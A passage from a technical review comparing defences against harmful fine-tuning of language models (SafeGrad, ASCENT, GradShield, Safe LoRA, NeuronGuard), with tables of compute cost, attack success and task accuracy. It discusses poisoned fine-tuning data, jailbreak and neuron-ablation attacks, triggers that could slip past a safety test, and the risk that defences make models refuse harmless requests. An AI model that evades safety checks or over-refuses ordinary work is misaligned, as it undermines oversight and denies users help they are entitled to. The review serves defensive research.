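To choose K, Qi and colleagues measured how well the safety gradient keeps its direction. Their retention score is the cosine between the 32-part gradient at one refresh and the one computed k steps later, averaged over the weight matrices. They chose the largest k that kept retention above 0.8. Retention was still above 0.8 at 16 steps for all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, so they set K to 16.

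A retention of 0.8 still leaves much of the conflict in place. Suppose a trainer projects the task gradient against a stored direction whose cosine with the current safety gradient is R. The component of the task gradient along the stored direction contains a fraction R of the conflict, and removing it reduces the conflict along the current direction by R times that amount. If the rest of the task gradient is unrelated to either direction, the projection removes R² of the conflict, so at R = 0.8 it removes 64% and leaves 36%.

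Qi and colleagues also trained models at six refresh intervals. These are the GSM8K results, averaged over the four models, next to the relative compute from the formula.

| Refresh interval K | Relative cost, c = 1 | Relative cost, c = 10 | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 5.3% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 6.4% | 91.6% |
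| 16 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 7.3% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 9.4% | 92.1% |
| 24 | 1.04 | 1.42 | 11.7% | 92.1% |

Lengthening the interval from 4 steps to 16 raised attack success by two points and accuracy by nearly two. Lengthening it from 16 to 24 raised attack success by more than four points and barely changed accuracy. The other three tasks followed the same pattern. If c is 1, going from 16 to 24 saves only 2% of a task step, which hardly justifies the loss of safety.

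The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of an outdated gradient, because every refresh also comes with a calibration step of fixed length. At K = 4, the model takes four times as many of these safety steps as at K = 16, which probably explains its lower accuracy. The last two rows, K = 20 and K = 24, give a better comparison because both allow four calibrations in the 80-step runs, provided that the first comes before training and none follows the last task step. Attack success rose by about two points on each task between K = 20 and K = 24, which suggests that the gradient's age itself matters.

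An interval of 16 steps may be too long for other training runs, because the safety gradient's direction changes as the weights move, and some runs move them further in 16 steps. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000025, a quarter of SafeGrad's, so 16 of their steps move the weights about as far as 4 of SafeGrad's, ignoring differences in LoRA settings. By the same estimate, their whole 80-step run moves the weights about as far as 20 steps of a 1,000-step SafeGrad run.

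They also tested directly how well one gradient can predict changes in safety. They moved the weights along combinations of the 32 parts and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 100 new harmful prompts before and after each move. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.84 for moves of length 0.02 per matrix and 0.68 for moves twice as long.

The safety loss affects how quickly the gradient goes out of date. SafeGrad's KL loss against the reference model would work poorly if the gradient were refreshed infrequently. Its gradient starts at zero, so the model would have no protection until the first refresh. Later, the gradient can reverse if the stored correction pushes the model past its starting point. ASCENT's score probably has a steadier gradient, because the four models complied with 24% to 39.5% of the harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and had plenty of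 room to improve.

Using an inaccurate safety gradient can raise attack success more than reusing an old one. When Qi and colleagues replaced their estimate with an earlier version that passes the judge's signal through an extra approximation, attack success rose by 6 to 8 points in all 16 settings. Lengthening the interval between safety gradient computations from 16 steps to 24 raised it by an average of 3.6 to 4.7 points.

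### What each of ASCENT's refreshes costs

Qi and colleagues do not report training times, but their appendices give enough detail to estimate c by counting operations. For an 8-billion-parameter model with N weights, generating a safety answer takes about 2N operations per token. The judge is about the same size and takes 4N for its forward and backward passes, and computing gradients for all the model's weights takes another 6N. The total is 12N per token, compared with 4N for a LoRA task step.

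Each refresh uses 50 answers, and each task batch has 64 examples. If all the texts are equally long, c is 50 × 12 / (64 × 4), or about 2.3, and the relative computation at K = 16 is 1.15. But AG News items are short, and if the safety answers are four times as long as the task examples, c is 9.4 and the relative computation is 1.59. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion weights per token, the judge alone would take more computation than the rest of the refresh.

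The delay is probably longer than the operation count suggests. The model generates one token at a time, so a 300-token answer takes 300 sequential passes, even if all 50 answers are generated in parallel. ASCENT also has to decompose 224 gradient matrices for Llama-3.1-8B, seven in each of its 32 layers. Computing only the 32 largest components of each matrix is much faster than a full decomposition, but the paper does not specify the algorithm.

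Memory may be a bigger obstacle. The judge takes 16 GB, and the gradients of the 224 matrices take another 14 GB at two bytes per number, unless the trainer decomposes and discards each one as soon as it is ready. The parts that ASCENT stores need only about 170 MB. A LoRA job that fits on one GPU during ordinary steps could therefore run out of memory at a refresh.

A trainer could avoid most of this cost by using cross-entropy on fixed refusals as the safety loss. With 50 safety examples of the same length as the task examples, c would be 0.8 under LoRA, and the relative cost at K = 16 would be 1.05. This would give up the advantage of judging the model's own answers. The ASCENT experiments did not test this loss.

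### Directions computed before training

A trainer can also compute the safety directions once, before training, and use them for the whole run. Even with c = 10, this adds only 1% to the computation for a run of 1,000 steps.

SPF, from Zhang and colleagues, relies on the finding that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that the gradients of different harmful prompts are close to combinations of a few shared directions. Task gradients spread over many more directions. SPF removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far safety can drift while the task loss still converges. A subspace can protect several kinds of refusal at once, which a single average gradient may fail to do.

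Zhang and colleagues also find that one example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. *Safety at One Shot* supports this but is not independent confirmation, because it comes largely from the same researchers. If the finding holds, there is less reason to reuse an old direction. With task batches of ten, the gradient for one safety example of the same length takes a tenth of the compute of the task gradient (c = 0.1). Training would then take 1.1 times the compute of fine-tuning on the task alone if the safety gradient were recomputed at every step, and 1.006 times if it were recomputed every 16 steps.

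Entesari and Fazlyab describe SaLoRA as computing a safety direction from the safety set once, before training, and projecting it out of the task gradient at every step. The ASCENT paper instead describes a fixed safety module built into the LoRA adapter, with rank 32 in its tests, so the two papers may have tested different versions. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, SaLoRA gave almost no protection.

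One possible reason is that Entesari and Fazlyab had just given their models three passes of safety training on 5,000 examples, and they used the same examples as the safety set. If SaLoRA's direction was the average gradient on those examples, it may have been mostly noise, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum. Any method that computes the gradient of a safety loss before fine-tuning has this problem if the developer has already minimised that loss. A score based on the model's own answers does not have a minimum at that point in training, so its gradient should be more informative.

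GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a "harmful-resistant null space". For a layer input a produced by harmful prompts, a null-space constraint requires the weight change to satisfy ΔW a = 0, so the layer's output for that input stays exactly the same. If every adapted layer meets this condition, the inputs to later layers don't change either, so the protection lasts however far the weights move, whereas a stored gradient becomes outdated. This holds only for the inputs that the trainer included. New harmful prompts can produce other inputs, and covering more inputs leaves the adapter fewer directions in which to learn the task.

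### Directions taken from two versions of a model

Some methods need no safety gradient. They use the weight difference V between a released chat model and its base model. V includes the effect of safety training, but also the effects of all the other training that turned the base model into a chat model.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) applies this idea after fine-tuning, so it adds no computation to the training steps. For each layer, it computes CΔW, where ΔW is the LoRA change and C is either the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ or a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖. If the cosine between CΔW and ΔW is below a threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. On an H100 GPU, computing C took 2.17 seconds with the exact formula and 0.0086 seconds with the approximation. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this correction in about 11% of its layers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

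If V is a square matrix with an inverse, Safe LoRA's exact projection is the identity matrix and removes nothing from ΔW. Yet the exact version restored safety in the paper's tests. After training on purely harmful data, the model's average harm score was 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.06 for the approximation. Either V had no inverse in the layers concerned, or rounding errors affected the calculation.

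The approximation is not a projection, because doubling V also doubles C. It multiplies every part of the LoRA change by at most V's largest singular value. If that value is 0.5, each corrected layer loses at least half its change. Some of Safe LoRA's protection may therefore come from undoing the fine-tuning. This would fit Entesari and Fazlyab's results, in which models corrected with Safe LoRA kept their refusals but learned almost no mathematics.

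*AsFT* uses the same weight difference during training. It adds a penalty to the task loss,

λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

which discourages changes outside the directions in V. SafeGrad blocks one direction and leaves the others free, while AsFT favours the directions in V and restrains the rest. The paper justifies this by showing that harmful fine-tuning moves Llama-2-7B almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But random changes were also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.0085. In a space with so many dimensions, most harmless learning is probably nearly perpendicular too, so the penalty restrains it as well.

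The penalty is also why AsFT can be slow even though it computes no safety gradient. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, multiplying I − C by the full matrix ΔW takes about 137 billion operations, and the backward pass adds to that. Under LoRA, processing a task batch of 300 tokens takes about 20 billion operations for the same matrix.

Most of this work is avoidable. Since ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, BA, the trainer can multiply I − C by B first, which takes about 0.27 billion operations at rank 8. It can then compute the length of the final product using only small matrices. Differences in the code could therefore explain why AsFT was slow in one study and not in another.

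### Screening the data with one safety gradient

GradShield, from Hu and colleagues, computes the safety gradient for a single harmful prompt on the original model and uses it to screen the fine-tuning data. Its safety score is the model's logit (the raw score it turns into a probability) for "I" as the first word of the answer, minus its logit for "Sure". Refusals often begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". The score seems to measure more than word choice, because training on harmful answers that opened with "I can help" also raised the logit for "Sure".

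GradShield scores each training example by the inner product of its update with this safety gradient. Scoring takes about as much computation as one pass over the data. It then fits one bell curve or a mixture of two to the scores, uses the fit to choose a cut-off, and removes the examples most likely to cause harm.

The provider does not need to score the data for every job. GradShield first fine-tunes normally and scores the data only if the resulting model fails a safety test. It then applies a cut-off to the scores and fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining examples. If a job makes ten passes over the data, a failure adds one pass for scoring and up to ten for retraining, which brings the total to about 2.1 times the original compute. Trying a second cut-off raises it to about 3.1 times. Hu and colleagues found that the first cut-off was enough in almost all of their experiments.

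If a share p of jobs fails the test and each job makes E passes over its data, the average relative cost is

1 + p(1 + 1/E),

leaving out the cost of the safety tests. With ten passes and a failure rate of 5%, this is 1.06. Computing a safety gradient at every step would cost about 2 for every job, including the harmless ones. If more than about 9% of jobs fail, it is cheaper to score the data before the first fine-tuning run, which costs 1.1 whether the data is harmful or not.

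GradShield computes its safety gradient on the original model and doesn't update it during training, although in theory the score should use an average over the whole run. Hu and colleagues chose the original model partly to save computation and partly because it has not yet learned from the harmful examples. Once a model has trained on many of them, removing one makes little difference, so that example's score would no longer reflect the harm the examples do together.

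Screening works best when a recognisable group of examples causes most of the damage. When ordinary instruction data gradually weakens refusals, there may be no such group to remove, and the earlier experiments that removed the riskiest examples still produced unsafe models. GradShield also depends on the safety test. Hu and colleagues assume the test is accurate and exclude hidden triggers and coded messages that could get past it.

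### Weighing savings against outdated directions

A direction computed once can provide much of the benefit, at least in short runs. In an ablation on two models and four tasks, Qi and colleagues compared ASCENT with a version that calibrates only at the start and keeps the same 32 parts. Average attack success was 32% without a defence, 12% with the fixed parts and 8% with regular refreshing. The refreshed version also took more safety steps, so newer directions may account for only part of the four-point difference. But OGPSA protected factual knowledge only with regular refreshing.

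Computing the safety gradient less often also lets a trainer use more safety examples each time. One gradient from 160 examples every 16 steps takes the same average compute as one from ten examples at every step. The better choice depends on v, the ratio of noise to signal in the squared length of one example's gradient. If v is 90, a new gradient from ten examples removes only about 10% of the true conflict, while one from 160 examples removes 64% at first and 41% once retention has fallen to 0.8. If v is 1, the ten-example gradient removes 91% at every step, while the 160-example gradient removes only 64% once retention has fallen to 0.8. Larger, less frequent batches are therefore better unless one example represents the whole safety set well.

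The refresh interval can vary during training. A trainer could compute a new safety gradient whenever the weights have moved a set distance, which takes almost no time to measure. Checking the safety loss would be a more direct test, but under LoRA a forward pass on a safety batch as long as the task batch takes half as much compute as a task step. Running this check at every step would take twice as much compute as refreshing the gradient every four steps.

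*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on five open models which suggest that safety has no directions of its own and depends on components that also strongly affect the model's other learning. If so, blocking those components would slow learning of the task, even if the trainer had just recomputed them. This weakens the case for blocking a whole subspace. It is still consistent with the finding that safety gradients have low rank, because a few directions can account for most of the safety gradient and also matter for other abilities. SPF and ASCENT partly avoid the problem by correcting only the changes that would reduce safety, but performance on a task that needs exactly those changes would still suffer somewhat.

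## Whether safety and task performance are both kept

In their own tests, Yi and colleagues found that SafeGrad almost perfectly preserved both the model's refusals and its ability to learn the task. When Entesari and Fazlyab retested it on other models, it prevented only about half of the damage to safety. Entesari and Fazlyab's own safety filter prevented nearly all of the damage, but the model learned far less on the one task where it had much to learn.

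### SafeGrad's own tests

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on SST-2 film reviews at five poison ratios from 5% to 25%. The mean harmful score was 49.4% with plain fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad, whose score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the poison ratio rose. Mean task accuracy was 94.3% with plain fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad, a difference of about five of the 872 test reviews.

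They then changed the task or the model. Each figure below is an average over poison ratios.

| Model and task | Plain: harmful score | Mixing: harmful score | PTST: harmful score | SafeGrad: harmful score | Plain: accuracy | SafeGrad: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | 49.4% | 22.8% | 11.7% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, AG News | 42.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
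| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2% | 20.9% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 53.1% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 45.5% | 30.3% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

PTST is a useful comparison because it uses no safety gradient. It fine-tunes the model without a safety system prompt (standing instructions placed before each request) and restores the prompt when people use the model, so it adds almost no training compute. At a poison ratio of 20% on SST-2, PTST had a harmful score of 14.2%. SafeGrad with cross-entropy scored 11.7% but took about twice the compute of plain fine-tuning. Only SafeGrad's KL version, which takes more compute still, was clearly safer than PTST, with a score of 4.4%. PTST lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on AG News and 2.6 on GSM8K.

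SafeGrad reached 66% accuracy on GSM8K, six points higher than plain fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include Gemma's accuracy before fine-tuning, so SafeGrad may have improved the model's mathematics or only limited how much it got worse. If training on poisoned data weakened skills that Gemma already had, staying close to the original model would have protected them. Yi and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between seeds.

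### The retest at 50% poison

Entesari and Fazlyab gave three models an extra round of safety training, then fine-tuned them for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They ran every method with three seeds and tested each resulting model on 700 harmful prompts and 200 task questions. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Safety filter |
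|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% / 94.0% | 54.6% / 97.3% | 44.5% / 96.7% | 34.0% / 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0% / 89.0% | 54.5% / 89.0% | 45.0% / 88.8% | 34.0% / 92.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 49.5% / 54.2% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% / 98.0% | 67.0% / 98.0% | 60.4% / 98.3% | 53.9% / 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% / 85.5% | 67.2% / 90.3% | 61.2% / 90.7% | 53.6% / 90.2% |
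| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% / 83.0% | 91.0% / 99.5% | 83.1% / 100% | 77.6% / 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6% / 85.0% | 91.5% / 98.0% | 85.0% / 97.3% | 78.5% / 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 82.4% / 35.8% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

A defence should prevent the rise in harmful score from the second column to the third. SafeGrad prevented between 48% and 65% of that rise in every row, and the safety filter prevented between 93% and 108%. A figure above 100% means the model ended up slightly safer than it began.

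The higher poison ratio does not explain why SafeGrad did worse here than in Yi and colleagues' tests. With only 10% poison, Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score on SST-2 rose from 35.0% to 43.7% under plain fine-tuning and to 39.3% under SafeGrad, so SafeGrad prevented only about half of the increase. At the same ratio, Yi and colleagues reported harmful scores of 51.0% for plain fine-tuning and 3.9% for SafeGrad.

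The two studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause. The retest used different models, twice as many training steps and a LoRA scaling factor of 1/8 instead of 2. Its starting models were also much less safe. SafeGrad's KL loss trains a model to imitate the starting model, including its harmful answers. An unsafe starting model therefore explains why SafeGrad's scores were high, but not why they rose above the starting level.

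The retest also favoured the filter somewhat. Entesari and Fazlyab varied the filter's settings on Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, one of the nine combinations in the table, but took the other methods' settings from earlier papers where they could. The variations hardly changed the filter's results, so tuning probably doesn't explain its lead. Lisa had a clearer disadvantage because Entesari and Fazlyab set the strength of its pull towards earlier weights to 0.01, a hundredth of the original default, and the original ablation suggests that this pull provides most of Lisa's protection.

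### How easy tasks hide the trade-off

For Qwen-3.5-4B on the film reviews, Safe LoRA, AsFT and the safety filter all appear to keep both safety and accuracy, but the model already had 94.0% accuracy and a harmful score of 35.0% before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning added only 3.3 points of accuracy, and none on AG News. With 200 test questions, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most differences between methods on these tasks are too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

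GSM8K leaves much more room for improvement. The next table covers Qwen-3.5-4B at a poison ratio of 50%. "Gain kept" is the accuracy improvement as a share of the improvement under plain fine-tuning.

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy | Damage prevented | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% | −7% | 105% |
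| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% | 49% | 80% |
| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% | 37% | 26% |
| Safety filter | 36.0% | 26.7% | 97% | 21% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% | 97% | −8% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% | 101% | −7% |

Safe LoRA and AsFT look safe because the models barely changed. Their harmful scores are almost exactly what they were before fine-tuning, and their accuracy is slightly lower. On SST-2, the same two methods reached 95.2% accuracy with harmful scores of 36.3% and 37.1%, but the accuracy was high because the model could already do the task. In its own experiments, *AsFT* reports less harmful behaviour and a 3.44% improvement in task performance, so the method doesn't always prevent learning. The published penalty may be too strong for this model and task.

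SafeGrad keeps more task accuracy than the safety filter but has a higher harmful score. Both can be compared with a baseline in which a provider sends each request at random to either the original model or the plainly fine-tuned one. To match SafeGrad's accuracy of 54.2%, the provider would have to send 80% of requests to the fine-tuned model, which would give a harmful score of 58.1%, nearly nine points above SafeGrad's. At the filter's accuracy of 26.7%, random routing would give a harmful score of 41.0%, five points above the filter's. At Lisa's accuracy, it would give 42.4%, which is better than Lisa's 53.2%.

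Entesari and Fazlyab argue that a fair comparison includes only methods that keep harm at the starting level and ranks them by task accuracy. The filter is best by that standard, which is the right one for a provider with a firm safety limit. Someone who can accept a small loss of safety might prefer SafeGrad, especially when little of the data is harmful. These are the GSM8K results at all four poison ratios, again as harmful score and accuracy.

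| Poison ratio | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% / 66.5% | 41.5% / 62.3% | 38.6% / 39.5% |
| 10% | 51.0% / 66.5% | 41.8% / 60.0% | 38.9% / 38.2% |
| 25% | 60.5% / 66.0% | 46.1% / 58.8% | 40.4% / 38.0% |
| 50% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 49.5% / 54.2% | 36.0% / 26.7% |

At 5% poison, SafeGrad keeps 92% of the gain in accuracy and the filter keeps 45%, while the filter's harmful score is only three points lower. The filter's score is lowest at 50% poison, but its accuracy also drops. That accuracy is uncertain, since the standard deviation between seeds is 11 points and another run in the same paper reached only 14.0%. The retest tested each method at only one strength, so it doesn't show whether SafeGrad with a larger safety weight would match the filter's harmful score, or whether a looser filter would keep as much of the accuracy gain as SafeGrad.

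### What the accuracy scores measure

Even GSM8K accuracy may measure mathematical ability less well than it seems to. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.5% in the tests by Entesari and Fazlyab and 82.4% in the ASCENT experiments by Qi and colleagues. After plain fine-tuning, it scored 35.5% in the first study, 86.0% in the second, and 65% in the NeuronGuard paper by Gao and colleagues.

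The scores are probably very low because Entesari and Fazlyab stop each answer after 256 tokens and look for an exact match with the final number. A chat model that explains every step may run out of tokens before it reaches that number. If so, much of Qwen-3.5-4B's rise from 17% to 63% comes from learning to write short solutions in the expected format. The test would still show whether a defence lets the model change its behaviour, but not whether it lets the model learn new mathematics.

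The AG News scores have the opposite problem. As released, Qwen-3.5-4B got all 200 questions right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.5%, but 78.6% in the ASCENT experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as correct if it contains the right label anywhere, so a long answer that discusses several of the four topics could pass. A model that learns to answer in one word would score lower even if it sorted news just as well as before.

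### Judges, thresholds and starting models

The harmful scores in different papers come from different prompts and different judges.

| Source | Harmful prompts | Judge | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 1,000 from BeaverTails | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Any answer flagged as unsafe |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 700 from BeaverTails | beaver-dam-7b | Harm probability above 0.4 in any category |
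| Qi and colleagues | 200 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Gao and colleagues | StrongREJECT, under six attacks | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Any answer flagged as unsafe |

The released Llama-3.1-8B has a harmful score of 55.3% in the second row and an attack success rate of 24.0% in the third. Qi and colleagues checked their judge by having Gemini-3.1-Pro grade the same answers. The two judges' scores never differed by more than two points in any setting, so the choice of judge has little effect on their conclusions.

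The threshold of 0.4, above which an answer counts as harmful, matters more. Entesari and Fazlyab report that the judge's median harm probability for the released Qwen-3.5-4B is 0.365, just below the threshold, so a small shift in the probabilities moves many answers across it. The extra safety training lowered the median to 0.296 and the harmful score from 43.0% to 35.0%, but it raised the 90th percentile from 0.707 to 0.738. With a threshold of about 0.7, the released model would have scored 10% and the safety-trained one about 12%, reversing their order.

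SafeGrad also looks weaker on the worst answers. After fine-tuning on SST-2 at 50% poison, the 90th-percentile score was 0.890 with plain fine-tuning, 0.843 with SafeGrad and 0.726 with the safety filter. SafeGrad prevented 31% of the damage by this measure, compared with 52% by the headline score.

A defence that preserves a model's initial level of safety still leaves the model unsafe if it was unsafe to begin with. The filter kept Llama-3.1-8B at its starting level on SST-2, but at that level the judge flagged 77.6% of its answers as harmful. Antibody, which begins with a more elaborate round of safety training, started at 42.6% and ended at 47.0%, with a task accuracy of 99.7%. On GSM8K, however, its harmful score rose to 72.1%. For a provider, improving the starting model may do more for safety than choosing a better way to combine gradients, provided that the fine-tuning method preserves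 the improvement.

In both SafeGrad's tests and the retest, the safety set, the harmful training examples and the test prompts all come from versions of BeaverTails, so the safety examples closely match the harmful ones. A real provider would not know in advance which kinds of harmful data a customer might upload, and its safety gradient could therefore be less effective.

### ASCENT and its matched controls

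In the ASCENT experiments, Qi and colleagues took the prompts for the safety gradient from HarmBench and tested on different prompts, from JailbreakBench. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 unpoisoned examples of each task. Each cell of the table gives the task score, then the attack success rate, both averaged over the four models. SAMSum is a dialogue summarisation task scored by overlap with a reference summary. GuardSpace fixes its safety directions before training.

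| Task | Before fine-tuning | GuardSpace | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 29.3 / 31.5% | 44.1 / 34.4% | 45.4 / 11.1% |
| AG News | 83.2 / 31.5% | 93.6 / 35.5% | 94.3 / 5.4% |
| GSM8K | 88.0 / 31.5% | 89.9 / 32.4% | 92.0 / 7.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.9 / 31.5% | 89.8 / 33.8% | 90.9 / 6.0% |

ASCENT had the highest task score and the lowest attack success rate in all 16 combinations of model and task. After GSM8K training with ASCENT, stronger attacks (WildJailbreak and four automated jailbreak methods) succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 44.8% on the original models. Models trained with Safe LoRA did learn their tasks in these experiments, averaging 90.3% on GSM8K, although they were already good at mathematics before fine-tuning.

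None of the four competing methods made a model safer than it was before fine-tuning, but most are designed only to preserve safety, whereas ASCENT repeatedly takes steps to increase it. A fairer comparison would add such steps to other methods, and Qi and colleagues built two control versions that do this.

Both controls use the same harmful prompts, judge, number of safety gradients, refresh schedule and safety step length as ASCENT. The first control takes a step along the full safety gradient at each refresh and trains normally on the task between refreshes. The second does the same but, like ASCENT, steps along only the 32 largest parts of the gradient. It lacks only ASCENT's damping, which shrinks the parts of a task update that would reduce safety. The results are averages over four tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

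| Method | Task score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.3 | 32.2% |
| Full safety gradient, normal task training | 67.6 | 16.7% |
| 32-part safety gradient, normal task training | 73.7 | 18.6% |
| ASCENT | 81.2 | 7.8% |

Repeated safety steps alone roughly halved attack success but lowered the task score by 7 to 13 points. Adding the damping more than recovered that loss and cut attack success by another 11 points.

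At the published settings, the damping removes at most half of any opposing component, so it should not be able to achieve this much. The same is true of the paper's main ablation. The safety steps have the same length in both versions, so they should disturb the task about equally. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher task score to ASCENT preserving useful task updates, but the control with normal training preserves all of them. They used one fixed sample of data and report no variation between runs, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result. They also did not include SafeGrad among the baselines, so the results don't show whether ASCENT's occasional safety gradient works better than projecting at every step.

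### What keeping the gradients separate adds

Good results for SafeGrad do not by themselves show that projection is useful, because a weighted sum also uses a safety gradient. SafeGrad with cross-entropy has a harmful score of 11.7%, compared with 32.7% for mixing, but the two methods may train on very different amounts of safety data. Counting repeats, mixing trains on 1,000 safety examples, since it makes ten passes over a set of 100. If SafeGrad's safety batches hold ten examples, it trains on 10,000 over its 1,000 steps. The extra data could account for some or all of the 21-point gap.

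In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2 with NeuronGuard and with versions that each lack one of its components. "Jailbreaks" is the average attack success rate over five methods of rewriting a harmful prompt. NeuroStrike switches off the neurons the model relies on most to refuse.

| Version | Task accuracy | Jailbreaks | NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 25% | 89% |
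| Refusal loss only | 92% | 9% | 71% |
| Full safety loss, plain sum of gradients | 59% | 12% | 80% |
| Full safety loss, both gradients projected | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| NeuronGuard, one gradient projected at random | 92% | 1% | 4% |

At face value, this is the strongest evidence for projection. With the same losses, adding the gradients directly lowered accuracy to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and left the model vulnerable to attack.

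The geometry of the updates does not explain such a large difference. If the safety gradient were much longer than the task gradient, a plain sum could prevent the model from learning its task. Correcting the safety gradient would then help, because the correction gives the task more weight in the update. But projecting both gradients adds this weight at every conflicting step, while NeuronGuard's random choice adds it at only about half of them. The version that projects both should therefore have learned the task at least as well as NeuronGuard, yet its accuracy was 26 points lower. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the results are averages over ten seeds. Some other difference between the versions may be responsible, and testing the plain sum with several weights would help to find it.

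NeuronGuard lowered accuracy by an average of about three points across three models and four tasks, compared with no defence, and by seven points for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Its protection against attacks is impressive, but the experiments don't measure the damage done by fine-tuning, because they don't include poisoned data or the original models' attack success rates.

The safety filter performed similarly on the two easy tasks to primal-dual training, which adds the losses and adjusts the weight over time. Together, these tests are good evidence that a safety gradient helps, but only weak evidence that projecting or filtering is better than a well-chosen weighted sum.

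### Comparisons at equal compute

None of these papers compares complete methods at equal compute. ASCENT comes closest, with two controls that compute the same number of safety gradients as ASCENT itself. But those controls test only different ways of using a gradient that takes a lot of compute, not what a simpler method could achieve in the same computing time.

A plain weighted sum that uses SafeGrad's safety loss and safety batches would be a fair baseline for SafeGrad, since the two take about the same amount of computation. The comparison would need several values of ρ, because projection changes the effective safety weight from step to step.

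Computing time spent before fine-tuning should also count. *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) strengthens a model during the provider's own safety training. It perturbs the model in directions perpendicular to the gradients of harmful data, so that the perturbations do not help the model learn harmful behaviour, and concentrates the training on the layers that matter most for safety. On four models and the usual three tasks, this reduced harmful scores by about 60% compared with competing methods, and task performance remained stable. A provider would run this training once per model, and customers' fine-tuning steps would need no extra computation. If the result holds up at high poison ratios and on tasks where the model has much to learn, a safety gradient at every step would have to offer a substantial further improvement to justify the computation it adds.

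### Harmless data and unnecessary refusals

Most customers do not poison their data, but SafeGrad's tests and the retest report harmful scores only for runs with at least 5% poisoned data. Harmless data can also make models less safe. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on several datasets, including 100 random examples from Alpaca, 100 from GSM8K and a set of dialogue summaries, and every dataset made the models more harmful.

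ASCENT gets good results in its experiments on harmless data, but none of its four tasks consists of open-ended instructions, which weakened refusals most in the broader tests of chat models. DualSelect, which chooses safety examples by their conflict with the task, was tested on ordinary instructions, but these were mixed with potentially unsafe conversations. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) extends this kind of defence to code generation, with training terms that preserve the model's safe preferences and reinforce refusals.

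The main papers on SafeGrad, the safety filter, ASCENT and NeuronGuard also don't test whether the models start refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Measuring task accuracy helps detect such refusals, but film reviews and school mathematics problems look nothing like dangerous requests, so a model could do well on both and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

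The risk of overcaution is probably greatest for methods that make a model safer than it was originally. ASCENT cut attack success to between 17% and 35% of its starting level, depending on the task. Qi and colleagues didn't use JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, which could have shown whether this made the models overcautious. NeuronGuard uses harmless prompts to locate the safety neurons, but its safety loss doesn't reward helpful answers to them. SafeGrad's KL loss is less likely to cause overcaution because it trains the model to behave as it did before fine-tuning, rather than to refuse more.

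### Larger models and reinforcement learning

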